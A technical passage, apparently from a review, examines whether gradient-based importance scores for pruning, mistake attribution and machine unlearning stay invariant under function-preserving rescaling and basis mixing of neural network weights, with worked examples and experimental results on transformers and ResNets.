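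Asiaee's proof of invariance is this calculation for a general factor c. The variance grows by c² and the squared norm shrinks by c², so their product stays constant. However, the proof only rescales the neuron being scored. In earlier layers, rescaling neurons in the next layer also changes the outgoing weights W_j. For example, two neurons with a variance of 1 and outgoing weights of (3, 1) and (1, 2) have scores of 10 and 5. Rescaling the second neuron of the next layer by 10 changes the outgoing weights to (3, 10) and (1, 20) and the scores to 109 and 401. The order reverses although the network computes the same function. The score is fully invariant to ReLU rescaling only in the last hidden layer, because that layer feeds the network's outputs, whose scale is fixed.

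Computing the score requires a forward pass over a set of examples, with no gradients or labels. The score's main weakness is that it treats neurons separately. Adding the scores of several removed neurons would be correct if their outgoing weight vectors were perpendicular, but in general neurons interact. Asiaee measured these interactions in a small image classifier, using the curvature matrices of random groups of 32 neurons. The norm of the off-diagonal entries, which represent the interactions, averaged 0.849 of the norm of the whole matrix.

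### Balancing paired norms

Balancing makes an existing score invariant by always calculating it at the same member of the orbit. For a pair of weight blocks A and B, Kim multiplies B by c and divides A by c, where

c = √(‖A‖/‖B‖).

Both norms then equal √(‖A‖·‖B‖). If someone has already multiplied B by d and divided A by d, the formula gives c/d instead of c. This cancels the earlier rescaling, so the balanced pair is the same.

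In the small network, the first neuron's weights change from (2, 1) to (1.41, 1.41) and the second's from (1, 3) to (1.73, 1.73). At the new weights, the raw gradient is 1.41 for each of the first neuron's weights and 1.73 for each of the second's. The joint gradient norms are 2 and 2.45, and they are the same whichever member of the orbit we start from.

For attention heads, balancing adds only the work of calculating some norms and rescaling the weights and biases before the usual backward pass. In a ReLU network with several hidden layers, a weight that leaves one neuron also enters another, so balancing one neuron can unbalance its neighbours. A program then has to go through the layers repeatedly until the norms settle. Balancing also fails if one of the blocks is entirely zero.

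Choosing the balanced member is a convention, because every member of the orbit computes the same function. One argument for it is that balancing gives the smallest sum of squared weights (4 instead of 5 for the first neuron), so weight decay pushes networks towards it. But another penalty could favour another member, and other standards are also reasonable, such as the one Gonon and colleagues use, in which every hidden neuron's incoming weights have a norm of 1.

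Different conventions for fixing the scale can give different rankings. Suppose components X and Y already have balanced weights, and the gradient norms of their two blocks are 4 and 1 for X and 2.5 and 2.5 for Y. The joint norms are 4.12 for X and 3.54 for Y, so X ranks higher. If we rescale each component until its two gradient norms are equal, X's become 2 and 2. Its joint norm falls to 2.83 while Y's stays at 3.54, so Y ranks higher. Both rankings are invariant to rescaling, and there is no reason based on the function to prefer either one.

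A balanced gradient is still a raw gradient, so it doesn't estimate the effect of removal. For example, if one component has two blocks, each with weight norm 0.1 and gradient norm 3, and another has two blocks, each with weight norm 2 and gradient norm 2, their balanced gradient scores are 4.24 and 2.83, although the first component has hardly any weight to remove. Kim's other score for paired blocks, which multiplies each block's weight norm by its gradient norm and combines the results, gives 0.42 and 5.66. This score equals the balanced gradient norm times √(‖A‖·‖B‖), so the two scores can rank components differently.

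### A score for whole products

None of the scores for paired blocks described so far is invariant under basis mixing. Suppose the loss depends on B and A only through their product BA, as in LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. Basis mixing replaces B with BG and A with G⁻¹A, where G is any invertible matrix, and leaves the product unchanged. Kim derives a score that stays the same for every G.

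Let D_A and D_B be the gradients for A and B, and define P = BᵀB, Q = AAᵀ and Ψ = D_A·Aᵀ. The squared score is

tr(P⁻¹D_A D_Aᵀ) + tr(Q⁻¹D_Bᵀ D_B) − tr(Q⁻¹ΨᵀP⁻¹Ψ),

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.

The formula is easiest to follow when A and B are single numbers a and b. Let M be the product BA, and let Z be the derivative of the loss with respect to M. By the chain rule, D_A = bZ and D_B = aZ, so D_A²/b² and D_B²/a² both equal Z². The third term subtracts one Z², so the score is |Z|.

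For matrices, the score is the norm of Z after removing the part that small changes in A and B cannot produce. Basis mixing leaves M, and therefore Z, unchanged. It also preserves the column space of B and the row space of A, which together determine the part to remove. The score is therefore invariant.

For a numerical check, let A and B be 2×2 identity matrices, and let Z be the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 4. Adding B's first column to its second and subtracting A's second row from its first leaves BA unchanged.

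| Score | Before mixing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Joint raw gradient norm | 7.07 | 8.66 |
| Joint gradient norm after balancing | 7.07 | 8.66 |
| Weight norm times gradient norm, both blocks | 10 | 15 |
| Signed sum of weight-times-gradient over A | 7 | 7 |
| Kim's product score | 5 | 5 |

Balancing has no effect here because A and B have equal norms before and after mixing. Equal norms determine one scaling factor, but not a whole matrix G.

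Computing the product score requires one backward pass and solving two small systems of equations of size r, where r is the number of internal coordinates. P and Q must be invertible, so the score can't be computed at the start of standard LoRA training, when one of LoRA's two matrices is all zeros.

This score also gives only one number for the whole product M. It can't rank the internal coordinates, because they have no matching coordinates after mixing. It measures the response to a unit change in M, not the effect of removing M. At x = 1, each neuron in the small network acts as a product of two weights, and both neurons score 1 even though they contribute 2 and 3. The signed sum of weight-times-gradient gives 2 and 3, but it can be zero when positive and negative terms cancel.

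Function-preserving changes that alter M itself, such as folding a normalization gain into the query and key weights, can still affect the score.

### The natural-gradient norm

The Fisher matrix F offers a more general solution. The natural gradient is F⁻¹g, where g is the ordinary gradient, and its squared length measured with F is gᵀF⁻¹g. Under rescaling by D,

(D⁻¹g)ᵀ(DF⁻¹D)(D⁻¹g) = gᵀF⁻¹g.

The same cancellation works for any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. The result is a single number for a whole group of parameters, and calculating it exactly is infeasible for large models. For the 138 million weights of VGG-16, F would have about 1.9 × 10¹⁶ entries. F also has no ordinary inverse in a ReLU network, because moving along the orbit does not change the predictions. As with Optimal Brain Surgeon, adding a small constant to the diagonal (damping) makes F invertible, but the score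 is then no longer exactly invariant.

Kim tests a cheaper version that divides each squared gradient by the matching diagonal entry of the empirical Fisher matrix and adds up the results over a head. Without damping, it is invariant to rescaling but not to basis mixing. It has another drawback as an importance score. If the same examples provide both quantities, each weight contributes

(average gradient)²/(average squared gradient),

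which can't exceed 1. A weight with a gradient of 0.001 on every example gets the maximum, whereas one with gradients of 5, −5 and 10 gets 0.22. The ratio measures how consistent the gradients are across examples, not how large they are. With only one example, as in the small network, every weight gets exactly 1.

### The scores compared

In the table, a pass means running the network forwards or backwards once over all the examples used.

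| Score | Unchanged by | Uses data | What it scores | Passes | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-magnitude | ReLU rescaling | No | Single weights | One forward, one backward | Counts paths that the data never use; does not cover attention |
| SynFlow | ReLU rescaling | No | Single weights | One forward, one backward per round | Counts unused paths; no bound on the change in output |
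| Output ablation | Rescaling, and basis mixing inside the component | Yes | Components | One forward per component, plus one | Slow; can miss redundant components |
| Variance times squared outgoing norm | Rescaling of the scored neurons; all ReLU rescaling in the last hidden layer | Yes | Neurons | One forward | Ignores interactions between neurons |
| Gradient after balancing | Rescaling of paired blocks | Yes | Weights or groups | One forward, one backward | Ranking depends on the balancing convention |
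| Weight norm times gradient norm | Rescaling of paired blocks | Yes | Groups | One forward, one backward | Changes under basis mixing |
| Kim's product score | Any basis mixing within the product | Yes | Whole products | One forward, one backward, plus two small solves | Cannot rank coordinates; does not estimate removal |
| Exact natural-gradient norm | Any smooth, invertible change of coordinates | Yes | Groups | One forward, one backward with per-example gradients, plus a huge matrix inversion | Infeasible for large models |

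## How much does rescaling change decisions in trained networks?

Rescaling can put the raw gradient scores of a network's components in any order, but how often this changes a real decision, and how much harm the change does, has to be measured. Two experiments did this by rescaling trained networks, scoring them again and comparing which components were removed. Gonon and colleagues removed individual weights from an image classifier, and Kim removed attention heads, mostly from language models.

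### Weight magnitude on ImageNet

Gonon and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, and then rescaled it at random. The network contains pairs of consecutive convolutional layers. For each channel between the two layers of a pair, they picked a factor of 1, 128 or 4,096, then multiplied the weights that produce the channel by that factor and divided the weights applied to it by the same amount.

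A batch normalization layer sits between the two convolutions, so its stored mean and its shift were also multiplied by the factor. This preserves the network's function in inference mode but not in training mode.

They then removed a fixed percentage of the weights across the whole network, reset the remaining weights to their values after the fifth epoch of the original training, and trained for another 85 epochs. Retraining therefore always started from unrescaled weights, so rescaling could affect the final accuracy only by changing which weights were removed.

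The table gives the final accuracy in percent. The unpruned network scored 67.7%.

| Weights removed | Magnitude, original network | Magnitude, rescaled network | Path-magnitude, either network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.0 | 68.8 | 68.6 |
| 20% | 69.0 | 68.7 | 68.8 |
| 40% | 68.8 | 63.1 | 68.6 |
| 60% | 68.2 | 57.5 | 67.9 |
| 80% | 66.5 | 15.8 | 66.0 |

When a channel's rescaling factor is 4,096, magnitude pruning deletes its shrunken outgoing weights early and keeps incoming weights that no longer affect the output. This did little harm when 10% or 20% of the weights were removed, presumably because retraining could make up for the lost channels.

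On the original network, magnitude pruning was 0.2 to 0.5 points more accurate than path-magnitude pruning at every pruning level. The advantage of path-magnitude in this experiment is that it prunes the same parameters after rescaling.

The experiment tests weight magnitude, not a gradient score. Raw gradients change in the opposite direction, so ranking by them would keep the outgoing weights and delete the incoming ones, which also disconnects the channel. Similar damage seems likely, but Gonon and colleagues did not measure it. They also used rescaling factors far larger than the imbalances that researchers have found in ordinary trained networks.

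### Rankings of attention heads

Kim tested gradients directly, with smaller rescaling factors. The main experiment used seven public classifiers built on fairly small language models (DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA). Their tasks include judging the sentiment of a film review (SST-2), deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) and recognizing paraphrases (MRPC).

Each of the 66 audits covers one layer and one pair of matrices that can exchange scale, either query and key or value and output. The value and output matrices together determine what a head passes on from the words it attends to. For each of the layer's 12 heads, Kim chose a factor between 0.125 and 10, then multiplied one matrix by it and divided the other by the same factor. After checking that the predictions were unchanged, Kim ranked the heads by raw gradient norm on 128 examples.

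Rescaling changed no predictions in any audit, but in the median audit only one of the three highest-ranked heads stayed in the top three. This is no better than chance, because two random selections of three heads out of 12 also have a median overlap of one head. The overlap in individual audits ranged from none to all three heads.

Three other scores (output ablation, the gradient norm after balancing, and weight norm times gradient norm) each selected the same top three heads before and after rescaling in all 66 audits. All three are invariant to this kind of rescaling by construction, so the result mainly confirms that the code was correct and that rounding errors were too small to change the selection. It is not evidence that the scores selected the right heads.

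Kim also divided squared gradients by the diagonal Fisher values in one layer of RoBERTa. Raw gradients kept one of the top three heads, while the Fisher version kept all three. The Fisher version's rank correlation over all 12 heads was 0.965 rather than 1, possibly because of damping.

### When a different ranking produces a different model

To see whether the changed rankings mattered, Kim removed heads according to each version's scores and compared the accuracy of the resulting models. Removing the three lowest-ranked heads in one layer produced accuracies that differed between versions by at most 1.47 percentage points. Removing the three highest-ranked heads produced accuracies that differed by up to 10.05 points.

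The effects were larger when Kim rescaled every layer, ranked all the heads in the network together and removed the lowest-ranked 15%. The largest difference in accuracy across 14 comparisons was 43.92 points.

That largest difference came from an ELECTRA model that classifies film reviews with 95.18% accuracy before pruning. Its accuracy fell to 50.92% when pruned by the original gradients and to 94.84% when pruned by the rescaled gradients. Each pruning removed 22 of the model's 144 heads, and 18 of those were the same in both. The original ranking removed all 12 heads in the final layer, while the rescaled ranking kept two of them. An untrained DistilBERT classifier also scored 50.92% on these reviews, so the model pruned by the original gradients had effectively lost the ability to do the task.

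The bad ranking came from the original network, and the rescaling happened to improve it. The difference is so large because pruning by one ranking removed every head in a layer and pruning by the other did not, even though the rankings disagreed about only four heads. With balancing, pruning removes the same heads from both versions of the network, but Kim notes that removing them can still damage the model.

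If a ranking is good, removing the highest-ranked heads should greatly reduce accuracy. In two of Kim's experiments, rankings from the original weights did much better on this test than rankings from the rescaled weights. In the first, Kim took a RoBERTa model that recognizes paraphrases and removed its seven highest-ranked heads in each of four rounds, recomputing the gradients each time. Accuracy fell from 91.18% to 68.63% with the original weights, but only to 82.11% with the rescaled weights.

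The other model was a vision transformer, an image classifier built from attention layers. Removing its 22 highest-ranked heads reduced accuracy from 98.51% to 15.75% when the ranking was computed from the original weights, and to 89.62% when it was computed from the rescaled ones. These raw gradients evidently identified important heads in the networks as trained, and rescaling by factors of up to 10 destroyed much of that information.

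After four rounds of removing the lowest-ranked heads from the same RoBERTa model, the original and rescaled versions had only nine of their 28 removed heads in common, but their accuracies were close, at 89.22% and 89.95%. With balancing, both versions lost the same 28 heads and scored 88.24%, slightly below either score without balancing.

### Smaller rescaling factors

Most of these results use what Kim calls aggressive rescaling, with factors from 0.125 to 10. The medium setting uses factors from 0.25 to 4, and the mild setting from 0.5 to 2. Kim compared the three settings in 324 audits of DistilBERT, varying the layer, the matrix pair and the examples.

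On average, 79% of the top three heads stayed in the top three under mild rescaling, 61% under medium and 51% under aggressive. Chance would give 25%. The other models were less stable, averaging 56% to 74% under mild rescaling and 36% to 44% under aggressive rescaling.

Mild rescaling changed which heads were removed from a whole network. The table shows the results for three RoBERTa classifiers when Kim rescaled the value and output matrices and removed 22 of the 144 heads.

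| Task | Lowest 22: heads in common | Accuracy difference (points) | Highest 22: heads in common | Accuracy difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 20 | 0.46 | 12 | 0.57 |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 19 | 0.40 | 13 | 18.47 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 17 | 17.89 | 11 | 7.35 |

For sentiment, the accuracy difference stayed below one point even under aggressive rescaling, but the two lists of the 22 most important heads had only 12 in common. Someone who only wants a smaller model may not mind which of two equally good sets of heads is removed. The mismatch matters more to someone who wants to know which heads contribute most to the model's performance.

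Stronger rescaling made the lists differ more but did not always increase the difference in accuracy. When Kim removed the 22 highest-ranked heads from the original and rescaled versions of the paraphrase model, the two versions had 11 removed heads in common under mild rescaling and six under aggressive rescaling, but the accuracy difference fell from 7.35 points to 1.47. The two versions can lose different heads and still have similar accuracy.

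The effect on gradient clipping also depends on the size of the factors. In a separate set of 216 audits of DistilBERT, mild rescaling changed the decision to clip for 3.4% of examples, medium rescaling for 10.0% and aggressive rescaling for 19.0%. The order of the examples by gradient norm hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.998 even under aggressive rescaling. Most of the changed decisions came from larger norms crossing a fixed threshold, so recalculating the threshold after rescaling should prevent most of them.

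### Language models, images and adapters

Kim repeated the comparison on other kinds of model. The "share kept" is the median proportion of the top group that remained in it after rescaling. For comparison, the last column gives the average proportion shared by two random selections.

| Model | Parts ranked | Size of top group | Share kept | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 12 heads per layer | 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
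| GPT-2-medium | 16 heads per layer | 3 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2-large | 20 heads per layer | 3 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| TinyLlama, attention | 32 heads per layer | 3 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| TinyLlama, feed-forward | 5,632 channels per layer | 128 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| LoRA adapters on DistilBERT | 384 coordinates | 12 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| LoRA adapters on RoBERTa | 288 coordinates | 12 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

In the rankings with many parts, far more of the top group remained there after rescaling than chance would predict. Rescaling by these factors therefore changed the rankings substantially but did not make them random. TinyLlama's query heads also share key and value heads in groups, which limits how independently their scores can change.

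GPT-2 and TinyLlama predict the next token of a text, and Kim measured their performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the correct token. When Kim pruned the three lowest-ranked heads in a single layer of GPT-2-large, the choice between the original and the rescaled gradients made little difference, changing perplexity by at most 0.21. The largest difference for GPT-2-medium was 3.17, where perplexity rose from 46.75 before pruning to 46.92 with the original gradients and 50.09 with the rescaled ones.

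Mild rescaling across a whole network affected the removal of high-ranked heads much more than the removal of low-ranked ones. Removing the lowest-ranked 15% gave perplexity differences of 0.84 for GPT-2-medium and 0.04 for GPT-2-large, while removing the highest-ranked 15% gave differences of 8.68 and 18.27.

For the LoRA adapters, Kim rescaled the internal coordinates between the two thin matrices and removed the lowest-ranked quarter of them. The original and rescaled versions lost substantially different coordinates, but the median accuracy differences were only 0.34 points for the DistilBERT adapters and zero for the RoBERTa ones. After two more epochs of training, the median differences were 0.23 points and zero, respectively. Retraining can make up for a different choice of coordinates, even though the removed coordinates still differ.

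No other group appears to have repeated either Kim's audits or the ImageNet experiment.

### Are ordinary networks already balanced?

In both experiments, the researchers chose the rescaling factors. If ordinary training leaves paired weights with nearly equal norms, large differences in scale may be rare without deliberate rescaling.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) studies gradient flow, or gradient descent with infinitely small steps. By the conservation law described earlier, gradient flow keeps the difference between two layers' squared norms constant. If the weights start small, so does this difference, and it shrinks relative to the norms as the weights grow. For example, squared norms of 0.02 and 0.01 have a ratio of 2, but if training adds 40 to both, the ratio is almost exactly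 1.

Du and colleagues also checked this with ordinary gradient descent by training a three-layer network from small, balanced weights. After 10,000 steps, the squared norms of its layers were 42.90, 43.76 and 43.68. But the argument does not cover networks that start with a large imbalance, because gradient flow would preserve that imbalance.

Kim measured the imbalance in eight public models (the seven language classifiers and the vision transformer). Within a head, the larger of the query and key norms typically exceeded the smaller by about 2%, and by at most 19%. For the value and output matrices, the typical difference was about 9% and the largest was 43%. The balancing factor is the square root of the ratio of the norms, so balancing these models required factors between 0.837 and 1.077.

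This range is much narrower than the mild setting of 0.5 to 2. Multiplying one matrix by c and dividing the other by c can change a head's raw gradient norm by at most a factor of c or 1/c. Mild rescaling can therefore double or halve a score, while balancing these public models would change any head's score by at most about 20%, and by about 3% if the gradients of its two matrices had equal norms.

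Kim tells practitioners that if mild rescaling changes a decision, the variation already present in ordinary models is enough to change it. This claim is too strong for these eight models, because two heads' scores could be far enough apart to keep their order under balancing but close enough to swap under mild rescaling. A direct test would compare each model's original ranking with its ranking after balancing.

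The repeated pruning of RoBERTa suggests indirectly that the natural imbalance had little effect on the result, at least in this model. When the lowest-ranked heads were removed, the final accuracy was 89.22% with the original weights and 88.24% with balanced weights, a difference of four examples out of 408. When the highest-ranked heads were removed, the accuracy was 68.63% in both cases.

Kim also tracked the imbalance while fine-tuning DistilBERT to classify film reviews. Accuracy rose from 50.92% to 90.48% over three epochs, but the median and largest norm ratios stayed the same to three decimal places. This run used small steps, as fine-tuning often does, and preserved the balance the model already had, so it does not show how balanced a model trained from scratch would be.

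### Imbalance under Adam and weight decay

Most large language models train with Adam or its variant AdamW, not plain gradient descent. These optimizers adjust the step size for each weight based on its past gradients, so the argument from gradient flow no longer applies. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, compared stochastic gradient descent with AdamW in small training runs. The quantity that gradient flow conserves for query and key matrices stayed nearly constant under stochastic gradient descent, with less drift at lower learning rates, but behaved very differently under AdamW.

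Weight decay does not necessarily restore the balance. AdamW's weight decay normally shrinks both matrices by the same percentage at each step, which leaves the ratio of their norms unchanged. Under plain gradient descent, the same shrinkage moves the matrices towards balance, because the loss gradients keep the difference between their squared norms constant while the shrinkage reduces it. Adam's steps do not keep that difference constant, so the shrinkage may not have this effect.

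The imbalance varies between models. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, found that the query and key norms in Pythia 410M, a public language model, drifted apart during training by a factor of up to about 6 in the deep layers. Balancing a pair with a sixfold difference requires rescaling by a factor of about 2.4, which is outside the mild range but within the medium one. A 101-million-parameter model that Kim trained with AdamW ended with query and key norms that differed by only about 16%.

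Near-balance is therefore common in the models measured so far, but not a general property of trained transformers. The head-pruning audits did not include Pythia, so it is unclear how much balancing would change its gradient rankings.

A large imbalance can also affect training after pruning. Kim trained a 123.8-million-parameter language model for 10,000 steps, rescaled its paired matrices by factors that increased with depth, and resumed training with a fresh optimizer. The rescaling barely changed the loss at the restart, but after 5,000 more steps the rescaled model had a perplexity of 24.62, compared with 20.84 for the unscaled model. Balancing the rescaled matrices at the restart and every 50 steps afterwards reduced the final perplexity to 20.85.

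Gonon and colleagues avoided this problem by resetting the weights before retraining. If someone prunes a rescaled model and continues training from its current weights, the rescaling could affect both which weights are removed and how the rest train.

### Tools that rescale models

Some tools rescale or mix a model's weights deliberately. Kim gives three examples from model compression:

- Weight equalization adjusts adjacent layers so that their weights cover similar ranges. This makes it easier to store the weights at low precision, a process called quantization.
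- SmoothQuant, another quantization method, moves scale from a model's internal signals into the weights that read them.
- SliceGPT rotates the internal representation before deleting rows and columns of the weight matrices. The rotation is a form of basis mixing.

*Path-conditioned training* introduces an open-source tool that rescales a ReLU network's initial weights and can roughly halve its training time. Because gradient descent tends to preserve differences between squared weight norms, some of the initial imbalance could remain in the trained network.

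These tools weaken the argument that natural balance makes the problem unimportant. If a company equalizes a model's weights and someone later prunes it using raw gradients, the ranking will partly reflect the equalization. Kim did not audit a model processed by any of the three compression tools, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Computing the scores before the tool changes the weights keeps the tool from affecting the ranking. Balancing the weights afterwards can undo a rescaling if it uses the same pairs of weights as the tool, but it cannot undo a rotation.

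## Do gradient scores used to explain and edit models pass the test?

Outside pruning, researchers use gradient scores to find the weights behind a mistake, to choose which weights to change when a model should forget some of its training data, and to split a network into parts to study separately. The papers that introduced these methods do not appear to have tested them on rescaled networks. The verdicts here therefore come from applying the transformation rule to each published formula, except where the papers on splitting networks include verdicts on their own methods.

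### Finding the filters behind a mistake

Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, look for the filters that make an image network misclassify a particular photograph. Their score, parameter saliency, takes three steps:

1. For image x, take the absolute value of the gradient of the loss for every weight.
2. Average these values over the n weights of filter k, which gives s_k(x) = (1/n)·Σ|∂L/∂w_i|.
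3. Standardize the result, using the mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k of s_k over a validation set: z_k(x) = (s_k(x) − μ_k)/σ_k.

Levin and colleagues added the third step because the averages were much larger in early layers than in deep ones, and because they wanted filters that are unusually important for one image rather than important for every image. Standardization also provides some invariance, although that was not their aim. Multiplying all of a filter's weights by c divides its gradients by c on every image. This divides s_k, μ_k and σ_k by c, so z_k stays the same.

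The score can still change if we rescale the filter's input channels separately. A filter has one slice of weights for each channel it reads. Rescaling channel p by λ_p divides the weights in that slice by λ_p and multiplies their gradients by λ_p. If m_p(x) is the sum of the gradient magnitudes in slice p, the average becomes

s_k(x) = (1/n)·Σ λ_p·m_p(x), summed over the input channels p.

Rescaling therefore changes how much each channel counts in the average. Standardization can't undo this, because it only removes a factor shared by the whole filter. The table shows a filter with one weight for each of two input channels, and a validation set of two images, A and B.

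| Version of the network | Gradient magnitudes on A | Gradient magnitudes on B | Averages (A, B) | Standardized scores (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 5 | 3, 1 | 3, 2 | +1, −1 |
| Filter's own output rescaled by 10 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.2 | +1, −1 |
| First input channel rescaled by 10 | 10, 5 | 30, 1 | 7.5, 15.5 | −1, +1 |

In the last row, the filter is unusually salient for image B instead of image A, although the network computes the same function.

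This can happen in ResNet-50, the main network that Levin and colleagues studied. Each of its convolutions is followed by a batch normalization layer, so we can multiply a channel's gain and shift by λ and divide the next layer's weights on that channel by λ. First-layer filters can't be rescaled this way because their inputs are pixels, whose scale is fixed.

The smallest fix is to average |w·∂L/∂w| instead of |∂L/∂w| and leave the other steps unchanged. Another is to standardize each slice before averaging, so that every channel's factor cancels. This keeps the raw gradients but requires a mean and standard deviation for every slice. It also gives a slice whose gradients hardly vary as much influence as one whose gradients vary a lot.

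### The ablation test on ResNet-50

Levin and colleagues tested the score by turning off the most salient filters for each misclassified image in the ImageNet validation set and measuring the network's confidence in its wrong answer. Turning off the top 100 reduced this confidence by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters and almost nothing for the 100 least salient. Confidence in the correct answer rose most when they turned off about 20 of the most salient filters. Turning off about 30 corrected the most images, but still only 12%.

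They turned a filter off by setting its weights and its batch normalization shift to zero, which they say always makes the channel zero. That is true if the batch normalization layer recomputes its mean and standard deviation. If it uses stored values μ and σ, it instead outputs the constant −γμ/σ, where γ is the gain.

They also took one gradient step on a single misclassified image. Updating the 150 most salient filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected as many images as updating the whole network. It also corrected more of the similar mistakes on other images than updating 150 random filters did.

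These results are good evidence that the score finds relevant filters in the network as trained. Ablation gives the same result in every rescaled copy, so repeating the first test with scores from a rescaled network would show how much the dependence on input channels matters.

### Rare events instead of standard deviations

Wang and Sato (2023), in *Understanding Parameter Saliency via Extreme Value Theory*, point out that comparing standardized scores across filters assumes that every filter's average gradient follows a normal distribution. Under that assumption, a higher score always means a rarer value. Otherwise, a score of 3 may be very rare for one filter and fairly common for another.

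They therefore estimate the rarity directly. For each filter, they take the validation images on which s_k exceeds a threshold, its 90th percentile, and fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the amounts above the threshold. They rank the filters by the estimated probability of a value at least as large as the one observed. Rescaling the filter's own output divides the observed value, the threshold and the fitted scale by the same number, so the probability does not change. But the method still starts from the same average over input channels, so it fails the same test as the original score and needs the same repair.

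On ImageNet the two rankings performed almost equally well, and removing 50 filters with either one reduced confidence in the wrong answer by about 25%. But when Wang and Sato fine-tuned filters for one step, a much simpler rule beat both rankings by 5 to 10 percentage points on every measure. The rule was to pick the filters with the largest gradients in the last of ResNet-50's five groups of layers.

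The standardized score already favoured that group. The group contains only about 40% of the network's filters, but it made up 73.6% of the 25 highest-ranked filters under the standardized score, compared with 50.8% under the extreme-value method. This preference hurt the results when Wang and Sato trained a smaller network on handwritten digits and applied it to photographed house numbers, where the early layers also needed correcting. In that test, the last group made up 96% of the top 20 filters under the standardized score and 40% under the extreme-value method. Fine-tuning reduced confidence in the wrong answer by up to 2% with the standardized score and up to 6% with the extreme-value method.

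Wang and Sato suggest that the bias arises because early layers have larger gradients, and therefore larger standard deviations to divide by. This can't be the whole explanation, because if a filter's gradients are ten times larger on every image, the numerator of its standardized score is also ten times larger, and the score doesn't change.

The shape of the distribution is a more likely cause. Suppose one filter has an average gradient of 1 on 1% of images, another has 1 on half of them, and both have 0 on the rest. On an image where its average gradient is 1, the first filter has a standardized score of about 10 and the second has a score of 1. Rescaling the filters doesn't change these scores. Early filters detect edges and textures that occur in most images, so they may resemble the second filter more often than the first.

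### Choosing which weights should forget

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, first choose which weights to update and leave the others fixed. Their rule selects weight w if

|∂L_forget/∂w| ≥ γ,

where L_forget is the ordinary loss on the data to be forgotten. They usually set γ so that half of the weights qualify. For an image classifier, they then fine-tune the selected weights with random wrong labels on the data to be forgotten, while training on the remaining data to preserve accuracy.

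This rule uses raw gradient magnitude, so it is not invariant to rescaling. If the small network's single example is the data to be forgotten, the gradient magnitudes for (u₁, v₁, u₂, v₂) are (1, 2, 3, 1), so the rule selects v₁ and u₂. Halving u₁ and doubling v₁ changes the magnitudes to (2, 1, 3, 1), so the rule selects u₁ and u₂ instead.

The choice of weights seems to matter in practice. Fan and colleagues compared unlearned image classifiers with one retrained without the forgotten data, averaging the gap over four measures of accuracy and privacy. After forgetting a random 10% of the training images, the gap was 1.15 percentage points for SalUn and 7.15 for the same kind of random labelling without weight selection. After forgetting 50%, the gaps were 2.65 and 6.65. When they tried to make an image generator forget aeroplanes, selecting weights at random produced noisy or degraded pictures.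 The original network's gradients therefore contain useful information, but nobody has measured how much of it remains after rescaling.

The smallest fix is to compare |w·∂L_forget/∂w| with the threshold. Rescaling then no longer affects which weights are selected, but it still affects the fine-tuning that follows, because gradient descent depends on the scale of the weights. One can also defend the original rule by pointing to this dependence, but two copies of a model that differ only by rescaling would then forget differently.

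*WSS-CL* (2025), a later method for image classifiers, also uses weight saliency and describes SalUn as one of the most advanced techniques of this kind. WSS-CL would have the same problem if it selects weights by the same threshold on raw gradients. The score that Datta and colleagues (2026) use to select layers for unlearning already includes the weight factor.

### Ratios cancel the scale

Selective Synaptic Dampening, by Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, avoids fine-tuning altogether. It calculates each weight's diagonal Fisher score twice, once on the data to be forgotten and once on the whole training set. It selects weight w if

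F_forget > α·F_all,

and replaces it with

w·min(κ·F_all/F_forget, 1),

where α and κ are constants that the user chooses. Weights that matter much more for the forgotten data than for the rest shrink almost to zero.

Multiplying a weight by λ divides both of its Fisher scores by λ², leaving their ratio unchanged. Suppose w = 2, F_forget = 9, F_all = 1, α = 5 and κ = 1. The method selects the weight and divides it by 9, which gives 0.22. In a rescaled copy of the network where the weight is 20, the Fisher scores are 0.09 and 0.01, and the method again divides the weight by 9, giving 2.22. The edited weights still differ by a factor of 10, so the two networks compute the same function. The whole procedure therefore passes the test for rescaling.

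Foster and colleagues first wrote the rule with the retained data, then replaced it with the whole training set so that F_all needs to be calculated only once, after which the user can discard the training data. The scale cancels in both versions. It would not cancel if the rule compared the difference F_forget − F_all with a fixed number, because that difference is 8 in this example's original network and 0.08 in the rescaled one.

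The edit must also scale with the weight. Foster and colleagues describe an earlier method, Fisher Forgetting, as adding noise to each weight according to its relative importance for the forgotten data. If the importance ratio alone set the amount of noise, a weight of 2 and its rescaled copy of 20 would receive noise of the same size, which would disturb the first far more. Multiplying each weight by a factor set by the ratio avoids this problem because it changes both weights by the same proportion.

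Mixing the basis can change the ratio. Suppose two weights connect the same input to two internal coordinates of an attention head, and their gradients are (3, 1) on the forgotten data and (1, 3) on the rest. If the forgotten data is a tiny part of the training set, the ratios are about 9 and 1/9, so the rule with α = 5 selects the first weight. Rotating the two coordinates by 45 degrees, with the matching change to the output weights, makes the squared gradients 8 and 2 on both sets. Both ratios become 1, so the rule selects neither weight. Fixing a standard basis for each head before calculating the scores could solve this, but only if there is a reason to prefer that basis.

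A ratio also doesn't measure the size of an effect. A weight with Fisher scores of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁰ has a ratio of 100 even if removing it would hardly change anything. That does little harm here, since shrinking such a weight hardly matters either, but it makes the ratio a poor way to rank weights by importance in general.

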